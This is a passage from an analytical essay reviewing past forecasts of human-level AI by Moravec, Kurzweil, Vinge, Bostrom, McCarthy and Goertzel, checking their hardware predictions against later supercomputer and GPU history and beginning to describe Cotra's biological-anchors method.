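Moravec's 1998 forecast was at least his fourth. In the early 1970s he was a student of John McCarthy at Stanford, trying to get a computer to see in three dimensions. The laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow to do even that in real time. He concluded that doing the work of a whole nervous system was further off still. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed the forecasts that followed:

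| When he made it | Brain estimate | Machine and budget | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² ops | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | No new estimate | A supercomputer, with the effort that went into weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ ops | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ ops | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

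In the 1998 paper itself, he gave the last date as the 2020s.

His estimate for the brain rose a hundredfold, which adds fewer than seven doublings. Over the same years, the budget he assumed fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of about three million, which adds more than twenty-one. So roughly three quarters of the extra doublings came from the smaller budget and a quarter from the higher estimate for the brain.

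In 1974 Moravec imagined an AI project on the scale of the Apollo program. By the end of the decade it was clear to him that this would not happen, and by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely. In 1998 he expected the largest supercomputers to be powerful enough to imitate a person within ten years, but he thought their owners would keep them for physics. He argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to do this "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". In his view, humanlike machines would make economic sense only when about $1,000 could buy as much computing power as a brain has.

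Moravec's memory of the 1970s does not quite match what he wrote then. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) assumed that the nervous system had 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second. That makes 40 × 10¹² bits per second, which he put at about a million times the power of a PDP-10. A machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 would cost about $1,000 if he bought the parts in bulk, so a million of them would cost a billion dollars. He predicted that the same power would cost a million dollars within ten years.

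That required prices to fall a thousandfold by 1986. According to the price history in the same essay, electronics had been getting ten times cheaper every five years, and at that rate the drop would have taken until 1991. Moravec's early date therefore relied on the trend speeding up. He expected a hundredfold drop in the first five years because microprocessors were about to go into stoves, sewing machines and cars, and he had seen prices plunge in the same way when transistor radios and pocket calculators became popular.

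### Kurzweil's 2029 and Vinge's 2005 to 2030

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech recognition, made the same kind of calculation with a higher figure for the brain. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's estimate. He nevertheless expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, slightly earlier than Moravec expected the same money to buy far less computing.

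He could do so because he thought the growth was accelerating. In his data, the computing power a dollar bought had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He fitted a curve in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor parts would be only a few atoms wide. But he thought another technology, such as three-dimensional circuits, would take over, as new technologies had at least four times before.

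Kurzweil thought that errors in the brain estimate would move his date by relatively few years, but his own estimates differed by a factor of 1,000. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he gave 10¹⁶ calculations per second for reproducing what each region of the brain does, and 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron and connection in detail. Reaching the higher figure would take about ten more doublings of computing power, which would delay the date by ten years if power doubled every year and by twenty if it doubled every two years.

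He had also changed his dates for the hardware. In an earlier essay, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he expected a personal computer built from artificial neurons to reach the same 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2012. He reasoned that each step of Moore's law doubles both the number of computing elements and their speed, so the machine's power would quadruple every 18 months.

Kurzweil's best-known date is 2029, when he expected computers to reach human-level intelligence and pass the Turing test. According to the publisher's description of *The Singularity is Nearer*, he first made this forecast in his books of 1999 and 2005. The date leaves about six years after the hardware becomes cheap. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. Researchers would scan it slice by slice and later from the inside,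 using robots the size of blood cells that travel through the capillaries. He thought those robots would be practical by 2030, which is too late for them to help meet the 2029 date.

He knew that software was improving more slowly than hardware. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled every six years, while the computing power a dollar bought doubled every year. At those rates, over twenty years, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about a million and programmers' productivity by a factor of about ten.

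Kurzweil's other famous date, 2045, is for the "singularity", not for human-level AI. He uses the term for a period of technological change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument as largely an extrapolation of hardware, combined with a guess about how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society.

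The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had popularized the word "singularity" with a somewhat different meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) used it for the creation of intelligence greater than human. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Such intelligence might come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He based the dates largely on the trend in computer hardware, which mattered for every route except biology.

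Vinge also reported that participants at a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine disagreed about the brain's computing power. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of it. Most agreed with Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak. Vinge thought that if this group was right, the singularity might never happen.

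His range is nearly the same as the majority's dates for hardware, although he expected software to take longer. He thought writing the program would probably involve many false starts, so the first such machines would need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. The range seems to leave little time for the software delay, unless the hardware came early.

### Did the hardware arrive on time?

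The fastest supercomputers reached the speeds Bostrom had forecast within the periods he gave. In a postscript of October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, well within his window of 2004 to 2008. On TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, the American machine Summit passed his upper bound in June 2018 with 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Japan's Fugaku reached 4.2 × 10¹⁷ in June 2020, which also exceeds the unrounded value of that bound. Both dates fall within his window of 2015 to 2024. From December 1997 to June 2020, the record speed doubled about every 15 months on average, halfway between the two doubling times he had assumed.

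Part of this growth came from bigger budgets. A 3 × 10¹² ops machine that the US government had ordered by 1997 cost $94 million, while Fugaku cost roughly a billion dollars to develop. In a 2000 postscript, Bostrom wrote that the relevant measure was how much computing power a fixed sum, such as $100 million, could buy.

The forecasts for cheap machines provide a stricter test, and here Moravec did much better than Kurzweil. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a $1,999 graphics card that can perform about 10¹⁴ operations per second on 32-bit numbers. American consumer prices nearly doubled between 1998, when Moravec made his forecast, and 2025, so the card cost about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. A graphics card is only part of a computer, and it reaches its top speed only on work that divides into many similar pieces. But the brain's work probably divides this way, and Moravec's forecast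 ran to 2030.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Bostrom: 10¹⁴ ops in a supercomputer, 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom: 10¹⁷ ops in a supercomputer, 2015 to 2024 | 2018, or 2020 for 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer by 2010 | 2013 |
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ ops for $1,000 in the 2020s | About 2025, after inflation |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 around 2023 | Not by 2025; short by a factor of about 200 on 32-bit numbers |

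32-bit arithmetic is arguably the wrong measure for Kurzweil, because he assumed that machines would do the simple sums of a neural network at least 100 times more cheaply than conventional calculations. Something like this has happened, since AI chips now work with much less precise numbers. Nvidia advertises about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on the same card with 4-bit numbers, the least precise of these. That is a sixth of Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for the brain and a third of his 2005 estimate, so he was still early, but by a few years instead of a decade.

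Kurzweil wrongly expected the doubling time for computer power to keep shrinking. In 2000 Moravec estimated that the personal computers of 1999 had a millionth of a brain's power. Getting from those computers to the RTX 5090 took about twenty doublings in 26 years, or one every 16 months. This is slower than the yearly doubling both men saw in the late 1990s, let alone the faster rates on Kurzweil's curve.

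Whether these machines match a brain depends on how much computation the brain is estimated to do, and no experiment has settled that. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared several ways of estimating it, including counting signals at synapses, as Bostrom did, and scaling up from a part of the brain that researchers can imitate, as Moravec did. Counting signals and the work inside neurons gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and saw less than a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

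Carlsmith's central figure is ten times Moravec's and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. The fastest supercomputers passed the bottom of his 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ range in 2002, the middle in 2008 and the top in 2018. If he is roughly right, a few laboratories have for years had enough raw speed to run a human-level AI. The Blue Brain project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, set out to model a small piece of cortex in detail. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain in that much detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ ops, far above Carlsmith's range. But Blue Brain aimed to reproduce the biology, and an intelligent machine may not need most of it.

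### Bostrom's case for the software

Bostrom thought researchers could get the software by imitating the brain. They would need the brain's learning rules, a suitable starting structure for the artificial network, and sensory input, which he considered easy to supply. His "wild guess" was that neuroscience would provide enough of the first two in about fifteen years, by 2012. His main reason was how quickly the field had advanced, since computational neuroscience had barely existed fifteen years earlier.

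The guess would be hopeless if the brain depended on an enormous amount of inborn wiring, with a special design for each mental ability. Bostrom concluded instead that a few general learning rules, perhaps only two or three, produce most of the brain's abilities. His evidence included an experiment in which scientists redirected visual signals to the part of newborn ferrets' brains that normally handles sound, and that part became sensitive to visual features. Similarly, people who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also has much the same structure throughout, even in different species, and human intelligence evolved too quickly for much specific knowledge to be built in.

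Bostrom doubted that backpropagation could be one of them. This standard method of training artificial neural networks measures the error in a network's answer, then works backward through the network, adjusting each connection to make the error smaller. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", since training time rose dramatically with size. It also needed someone to supply the right answer for every output, which seemed impractical outside narrow tasks. He found Hebbian learning more promising. This method strengthens connections between neurons that are active together and doesn't need anyone to supply answers.

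AI researchers took the other approach. In 2012, the year by which Bostrom had guessed neuroscience would be ready, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used backpropagation to train a network of about 650,000 neurons on 1.2 million labeled photographs. The training took less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Their network won that year's main image recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field soon adopted the method. OpenAI also used backpropagation to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion adjustable connection strengths.

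Developers also don't have to supply answers for the main phase of a language model's training. The model learns to predict the next word of a text, and the text already contains that word, so developers can use billions of pages that nobody has labeled.

Bostrom picked the wrong method and the wrong source. The designers of image networks borrowed some ideas from the visual cortex, but progress since 2012 has come mostly from engineering, data and computing power, and neuroscientists still do not know exactly how the brain learns. He was closer to right in expecting simple learning rules, applied to large networks with little built-in knowledge, to produce a wide range of abilities, which they have.

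In his abstract, Bostrom promised to outline "the case for believing" in superhuman AI within the first third of the century. In a postscript of March 2008, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that someone could also make a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50 percent. People who quote the paper as a prediction of superintelligence by 2033 therefore overstate what he believed, at least by 2008.

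### Does enough hardware produce the program?

The main objection to all these forecasts is that a fast computer is useless for AI until somebody knows what to run on it. McCarthy made this objection to Moravec within weeks of the 1976 essay, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the field's ideas at the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also suspected that existing computers would be enough if someone programmed them well.

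McCarthy proposed a test of Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed and that computers were merely too slow to run them. A slow computer can do anything a fast one can, given enough memory and time. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 would need about 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours, to process one image as thoroughly as the human visual system does, and a newer model about nine hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times 44 hours of computer time. If brute force could solve vision, Moravec should have been able to show this on a single picture.

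The test shows that Moravec did not have the program, but faster computers might still have helped him find one. In the essay, he had argued that more power would let researchers try out competing schemes and improve them by experiment, and someone who waits nine hours for each picture cannot try many. He compared AI to aviation, where a strong enough engine will get even a clumsy aircraft off the ground, and designers can refine the wings afterward. McCarthy partly agreed, allowing that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

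By 1998 Moravec had a stronger reply, that AI had improved when its computers did. General computing power grew about a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because budgets shrank as fast as prices. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) estimated that an AI researcher's machine cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 by the end of that decade. After that, prices could not fall much further, so power rose instead, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those years, programs began to recognize speech and steer cars across the country.

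Bostrom used this history to argue that the failures of the 1970s and 1980s were no evidence against AI. On Moravec's scale, the machines of the time had about as much computing power as an insect, so nobody should have expected more than insect-level intelligence from them.

The timing alone proves little, since algorithms were also improving in the 1990s, and data and the number of researchers were growing. Chess is better evidence because computer companies wanted the publicity and gave chess programs access to powerful machines throughout the decades when other AI programs were limited to 1 MIPS. Chess programs improved steadily, from beginner level in 1956 to world champion level in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. But Moravec also credited "a handful of good ideas", and chess suits brute force unusually well because its rules are exact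 and it is obvious who has won.

Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman, two researchers who study the future of AI, looked at a wider range of tasks for a talk in 2010. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, reports that better hardware had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision. In many fields, however, the link between hardware and performance was weak, and better software often brought bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people working in computer science had grown about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved on anything like that scale. Sandberg suggested that progress in AI depended on rare insights, which do not come much faster when more people look for them, because each experiment has to finish before anyone can build on it.

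Moravec's forecast for robots is another test of the comparison. In 2000 he hoped that by about 2010 there would be "universal robots", as big as people, that could be programmed to do almost any simple chore. He thought this would take 5,000 MIPS, about the power of a lizard's brain. By 2010, ordinary personal computers were faster than that, but nobody was selling such a robot.

The success of neural networks two years later supports Moravec more. Backpropagation was decades old by 2012. The Toronto researchers added some improvements of their own, but they could not have trained their network in a reasonable time on the computers of the 1990s, and many experts had blamed the method for the poor results from small networks. Better hardware let researchers discover how well an existing method worked. McCarthy's objection still holds in a weaker form, because no one in 1998 could have predicted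 from the hardware trend which method would work, or how long after computers became fast enough someone would get it to work.

Estimates like 10¹⁴ ops also leave out training compute. Moravec realized that acquiring skills would take more computing power than using them. In 1998 he imagined factories where supercomputers, perhaps with 1,000 times the power that would fit in a robot, would learn from large sets of examples and copy the results into robots with modest processors. This is close to how companies now build AI models, but he did not account for the computing power needed for that learning when he estimated his date.

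## Why did some forecasters say that most of the technology already existed?

Some forecasters reached their dates by listing everything that human-level AI would need, crossing off what already existed, and estimating when the rest would arrive. This can make the goal look close, because crossing off two of three items seems to leave only a third of the work. Bostrom's *When Machines Outsmart Humans* is the clearest example. Others drew up similar lists but disagreed about what was missing. John McCarthy thought it was ideas, Hans Moravec thought it was computing power, and Ben Goertzel, a designer of general AI systems, thought it was mostly money.

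### Bostrom's list

Bostrom wrote the essay in 1999, dated it 2000 and published it in the journal *Futures* in 2003. His list had three items:

| Item | What existed in 1999 | When the rest would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Cameras, speakers, robotic arms | Nothing left to wait for |
| Hardware | A supercomputer running at about 10¹³ ops | Before 2019, for 10¹⁷ ops |
| Software | Models of the early stages of vision, an artificial retina and an artificial inner ear | Possibly within fifty years |

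Bostrom based his hardware date on Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM was still developing and that he expected to run at 10¹⁵ ops in about 2005. His highest estimate for the brain was 10¹⁷ ops, a hundred times more. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 13.3 years at two years per doubling, so the fastest supercomputer would match the brain in 2018.

Bostrom's two-year doubling time was conservative, as he said, but his starting point, Blue Gene, was optimistic. For Blue Gene to be a hundred times faster than the best machine of 1999, speeds would have to double about every eleven months until 2005. If he had applied his two-year doubling time from 1999 onward, he would have reached 10¹⁷ ops in about 2026.

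In late October 2005 Blue Gene set a record of 2.8 × 10¹⁴ ops, slightly above the figure in Bostrom's postscript of that month but only a little over a quarter of the speed he had expected. Closing that gap takes 1.8 doublings, which alone would delay his date by about 3.7 years, from 2018 to 2022. But a supercomputer passed 10¹⁷ ops in June 2018, because speeds doubled about every 17 months from 2005. His date was right because this growth was faster than he had assumed, which made up for the shortfall in 2005.

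A delay of that size would not have bothered Bostrom, who wrote that the exact numbers mattered little and that computers would almost certainly match the brain well before 2050.

He described two routes to the software. One was to copy the brain's methods, much as he had proposed in 1998. Researchers already had reasonable models of the first stages of vision, and he imagined this work continuing until someone could build the brain's learning rules and overall layout into a computer. The result would have a toddler's ability to learn, and people would still have to educate it.

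The other route, which he admitted was more like science fiction, was to copy one particular brain. Microscopic machines would take a frozen brain apart and record the position of every neuron and synapse, and a computer would then simulate the whole network. Nobody would need to understand thinking to do this, but somebody would still have to learn how each type of neuron behaves and invent the microscopic machines. Researchers have since mapped small brains by photographing slices of them with electron microscopes. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many.

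Bostrom did not calculate the fifty years from either route. To do so, he would have needed to know how much progress remained and how fast it was happening. He had both figures for hardware, a remaining factor of 100 and a doubling time. For software, he could show that neuroscientists were making progress, but not how much more they needed to make. He acknowledged this and concluded only that it was reasonable to take the possibility seriously, adding that people who were sure AI would take centuries had no better evidence. His essay is therefore a good argument against ruling out human-level AI by 2050, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting it by then.

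### The five commentaries

*Futures* published five commentaries on the essay. Bostrom quoted and answered them in the next issue, in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. As he describes them, none offered its own date.

Ellen Jenkins criticized the inventory most directly. She called Bostrom's view that input and output were trivial his "by far most astounding claim". She objected that it seemed to equate processing signals with human experience, which depends on culture and emotion. Bostrom replied that people with severe sensory or motor impairments can still develop normal mental abilities, even though they take in far less information than cameras and microphones already supply to computers. He concluded that input and output would not hold AI back.

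His reply holds for thinking. If a person can learn to reason through a very narrow channel, a machine with equally good software should be able to as well. But such a person has a human brain, which can learn a lot from little information, so the example shows only that the devices are good enough for a system that already has the missing software.

The reply is weaker for physical work. Robotic arms existed in 1999, but most of those in factories ended in a simple gripper or a tool, whereas the skin of a human hand contains thousands of touch sensors. One of McCarthy's examples of an everyday ability was finding your keys in your pocket and taking them out. An arm that welds car doors is little help with that, however good its software. So whether Bostrom was right to cross this item off depends on the definition of human-level AI. If it covers only intellectual work, he was probably right,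 because a machine can do a lot of that work through a keyboard and a screen. If it covers every task that workers do, as Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI does, he crossed off a category just because some devices in it existed.

Jenkins also accused Bostrom of confusing progress on AI's modest goals with progress toward autonomous, highly intelligent machines. Bostrom answered that he knew most AI research had modest goals and that his argument did not depend on that research. His answer is fair, because his proposed ways of creating the software relied on neuroscience and brain scanning.

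Jerry Ravetz thought that anyone who followed the news about malfunctioning computer systems would soon lose their "fantasies" of machines getting smarter and smarter. Bostrom summarized the objection as the claim that large programs collect so many bugs that they cancel out the gains from faster computers, and noted that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had developed the same idea. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier complained that believers in AI accepted obvious flaws in present software for the sake of a future that might never come. He also complained that the field kept selling poorly designed programs under new names, such as "expert systems" and later "intelligent agents".

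Bostrom replied that this applied at most to programs that people write rule by rule, which tend to fail completely when something is slightly wrong. Brains work despite having unreliable parts, so software modeled on them might also tolerate errors. This was a good answer, because the neural networks that later succeeded learn their behavior from examples, so nobody has to write and debug it line by line. They still make mistakes of their own. In the same passage, Bostrom conceded that software seemed harder than the other two items.

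The other commentators said less about the inventory. Steve Fuller accepted that machines might outsmart people within fifty years but doubted that this would matter much unless ordinary people around the world had access to them. He also suspected that machines would mostly solve familiar problems faster and would fail at new ones. Bostrom answered that a machine modeled on the brain could use every method that people use. Graham Molitor largely agreed with the essay and pointed out that there were now faster supercomputers than the one it mentioned. Rakesh Kapoor objected on moral grounds that AI had no link to human values and would do little about hunger, poverty or war.

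### McCarthy and Moravec disagree about what is missing

McCarthy put the date when hardware became fast enough much earlier than Bostrom did. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that computers had been fast enough thirty years earlier, "if only we knew how to program them". AI researchers in the 1970s typically had about 1 MIPS, a hundred million to a hundred billion times less than Bostrom thought a human-level AI would need.

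McCarthy thought nobody could predict when AI would reach human level because the field lacked fundamental ideas. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) gave the time remaining as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years", a range he had used since the 1970s. He thought the range had to be so wide because researchers had not even identified all the main problems. One brilliant discovery might leave only a few years of work, or the field might need many discoveries, one after another. He did not expect AI to reach human level just through computers a thousand times faster, bigger neural networks or more facts in Cyc, a large collection of common-sense knowledge. He also rejected the idea, which he attributed to Kurzweil, that AI has its own version of Moore's law.

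He reasoned that when a computer does worse than a person, or needs an enormous amount of calculation to do as well, its programmers have not understood how people do the task. Deep Blue played chess by examining millions of positions for every one that a human player considers. The board game Go showed the problem more clearly, because programs still played it very badly in 2007. Nobody had managed to program what human players do, which is to divide the board into separate fights, analyze each one and then work out how they affect each other.

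In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its developers at DeepMind trained neural networks on millions of positions, had the program play against itself, and combined the networks with search, rather than writing out the skill that McCarthy described. These methods included new ideas, as he would have expected, but the program also needed far more computing power than any computer had in 1977.

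McCarthy's student Moravec argued in the 1970s that computing power was the essential ingredient missing from most plans for AI. He later recalled that McCarthy's view was then the orthodoxy, and that colleagues found his estimate of 10¹² ops "horribly pessimistic" because their computers were a million times slower. The argument about hardware therefore made AI seem far away at first, though it later made AI seem close. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec granted that existing hardware might conceivably be enough for reasoning but called the idea "preposterous for sensing". Human eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, enough to overwhelm the computers of the time before they had interpreted any of it.

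GPT-3 provides a rough test of McCarthy's claim. To produce one word, or part of a word, it performs about two operations for each of its 175 billion connection strengths, or 350 billion in all. A 1 MIPS computer would need at least 350,000 seconds, about four days, even if it had enough memory to hold the model. No one could have developed such a system on the machines of 1977.

McCarthy could have replied that developers use so much computation only because they understand so little, and that a well-designed program would need far less. This reply is consistent, but it makes his claim almost impossible to refute, because any success that uses a lot of computing power becomes further evidence of missing ideas. Only a human-level program running on an old computer would prove him right, and nobody has written one.

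The disagreement also affected who gave dates. Moravec could give them because computing power follows a trend, but McCarthy would not because new ideas don't arrive on a predictable schedule. McCarthy said that most AI researchers agreed with him that new ideas were needed. If so, a collection of dated forecasts from these decades overrepresents people who thought hardware was the problem, and the cluster around 2020 is weaker evidence of what the field believed than it seems.

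### Goertzel and the missing money

In *what would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that he had "a recipe for creating a human-level thinking machine" that would run on existing computers. The recipe was CogPrime, a design he had been refining since about 1996 and had just described in a 900-page book. His team was implementing it in a free software project called OpenCog, but he wrote that they lacked "proper funding".

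He estimated that the project would cost $25 million over five years. He wanted 33 people, including about ten AI programmers, five engineers to make the software run efficiently on many machines, and teams for robots and virtual worlds. At $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year, and hardware and an office would bring the total to $5 million a year. He thought a team outside the United States might do the work for $10 million.

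He expected this money to produce an "AGI toddler", a robot or animated character that could respond sensibly to a request such as to build something surprising out of blocks. He guessed this would take five years but allowed for anything from three to eight. He thought going from the toddler to a machine that could win Nobel prizes might not take much longer.

By his own account, though, the project needed not only money but also solutions to several research problems, each big enough for a doctoral thesis. His colleagues had built perhaps 40 percent of the design, mostly the parts that were useful for his company's commercial projects. He admitted that "40% of a brain doesn't yield 40% of the functionality of a whole brain", which is a good objection to measuring progress by an inventory of existing parts.

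He was confident because he judged that each part would very likely work, and that if all of them did, the whole system would too. But small doubts about many parts can add up to a large doubt about the whole. If a design has ten essential parts, each with an independent 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. That figure doesn't include the risk that the parts fail to work together.

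From 1998 to 2001, 45 people worked on general AI at Goertzel's company Webmind, a larger team than the one he was now asking for. He valued that work partly because it taught him what not to do. It lasted three years, less than the five he wanted, and the design improved afterward, but the episode suggests that a lack of money and staff had not been the only obstacle.

His later forecasts kept the arrival date a few years away:

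| Forecast made | What he expected | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | A "positive singularity" in ten years, if people really tried | 2016 |
| 2009 | The same event, with seven years left | 2016 |
| 2010 | An AGI toddler in five years, or three to eight, with $25 million | 2015, or 2013 to 2018 |
| 2024 | Human-level AGI in three to eight years | 2027 to 2032 |

The first two come from The New Atlantis's 2009 report on a conference held that year, and the last from *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024). In 2020 he still regarded money and infrastructure as the only real obstacles, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020).

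The earlier forecasts are very hard to score because they were conditional on effort or funding. No AGI toddler had appeared by 2018, but Goertzel could fairly answer that nobody had given him the $25 million in 2010. A forecast like this can be proved wrong only if someone pays for the project, so it is little help to a sponsor deciding whether to pay.

A survey that Goertzel helped to run casts some doubt on the importance of money. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) found that experts doubted massive research funding would make much difference, especially if it went to only a few approaches. h+ Magazine (2010), which published the first results, reported that all but four participants were active AI researchers and that most expected AGI fairly soon. They were optimists who might have benefited from extra funding, so their doubts deserve some weight. But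 $25 million is not massive funding, and Goertzel might have said that he was asking for enough money to do the work at all.

### What an inventory can miss

*Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay that calls Kurzweil too conservative about AI, claims that the hardware "is here now, though it's still pricey", and that existing software can produce an expert in any well-defined field. It says all that's missing is the breakthroughs that would let programs learn for themselves, which "could happen easily in the next decade". But a program that can learn any field for itself is most of what people mean by human-level AI, so having only that item left doesn't mean that little work remains.

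How much work seems to remain also depends on how finely a list divides it. Bostrom listed software as a single item, while McCarthy's 2004 slides divided it into about a dozen abilities. These included knowing how flexible objects behave, keeping track of what other people want and fear, taking in new facts without a redesign, and reasoning about things with no exact boundary, such as Mount Everest, which has no definite set of rocks. Two of Bostrom's three items look nearly done, while almost everything on McCarthy's list remains, though both men were describing the same state of technology. McCarthy added that his own ideas were most likely not enough.

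He doubted that anyone could complete such a list, and explained why with an old puzzle about using a barometer to find a building's height. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom. But you could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, lower it on a string and measure the string, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. There is no limit to the everyday knowledge that might solve the problem, so nobody can write it all down in advance.

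Sometimes a machine seems to have an ability only because its users are supplying it. McCarthy's example was MYCIN, an expert system from 1974 that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. Within its limits it did better than medical students and practicing doctors. But it represented only bacteria, symptoms and treatments, and had no concept of a patient, a hospital or death. It was useful because the doctors who used it had common sense, which someone who counted MYCIN as proof that machines could already do medical diagnosis would have overlooked. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy (1998) complained that slow progress had led many people to redefine AI so that humans kept the parts machines could not do.

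Bostrom left training data off his list. He knew that people would have to teach a brainlike machine, but he did not count the teaching material as something they had to supply. The omission would have mattered little if researchers had built the machine he had in mind, because a system that learns as efficiently as a child needs only about as much experience as a child gets.

The first systems to succeed needed far more text than a person takes in. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion words and parts of words. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for twenty years would take in about 220 million, less than a thousandth as many. The internet made collections of that size possible, but McCarthy noted in 2007 that programs still did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Researchers needed a method that could learn from so much text, and enough computing power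 to process all of it.

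## How did estimates of training compute arrive at 2050?

Training GPT-3 took far more computation than running it does. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train it, enough for the finished model to produce 900 billion words or parts of words. A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, would have taken about ten years to do the training. Hardware can therefore match the brain's speed long before anyone can afford to train a human-level AI on it. Moravec did not include the computation needed for training when he estimated his dates.

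In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on training compute. Scott Alexander (2022) recounts in *Biological Anchors* that the foundation had asked her when human-level AI would arrive. She forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took this to mean economic growth speeding up tenfold, to 20 or 30 percent a year. She defined it by its economic effects, but she pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, which is close to human-level AI.

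She split the problem into two questions: how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and when somebody could afford that much.

### Six guesses at the cost of training a mind

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra estimated how much computation had gone into producing the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. The answer depends on what counts as the brain's training, so she considered six possibilities, which she called biological anchors. *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists her figures for them.

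The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. A person reaches the age of 32 in about a billion seconds, and a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra set her median much higher, at 10²⁸, partly because engineered things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another reason was that a low figure would have implied a good chance that a model with the training compute of AlphaStar, a 2019 program that played the video game *StarCraft II*, would transform the economy, which AlphaStar clearly had not done.

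The evolution anchor counts all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons appeared, treating evolution as a long search that eventually found the human brain. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed, on average, as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. At several thousand operations per second each, over hundreds of millions of years, this comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

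Cotra gave most of her weight to three neural network anchors, which take only the brain's processing speed from biology. She assumed that a transformative model would do roughly as much computation per second of experience as a brain does. She also assumed that it would have about as many parameters, or adjustable connection strengths, as is typical of neural networks that run at that speed. Its training compute is then:

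operations per second of experience × seconds per training example × number of examples

Larger models need more training examples. Cotra drew on 2020 research suggesting that the number of examples needed grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples. This gave an estimate of roughly 10¹³ examples for a model on the scale of a brain.

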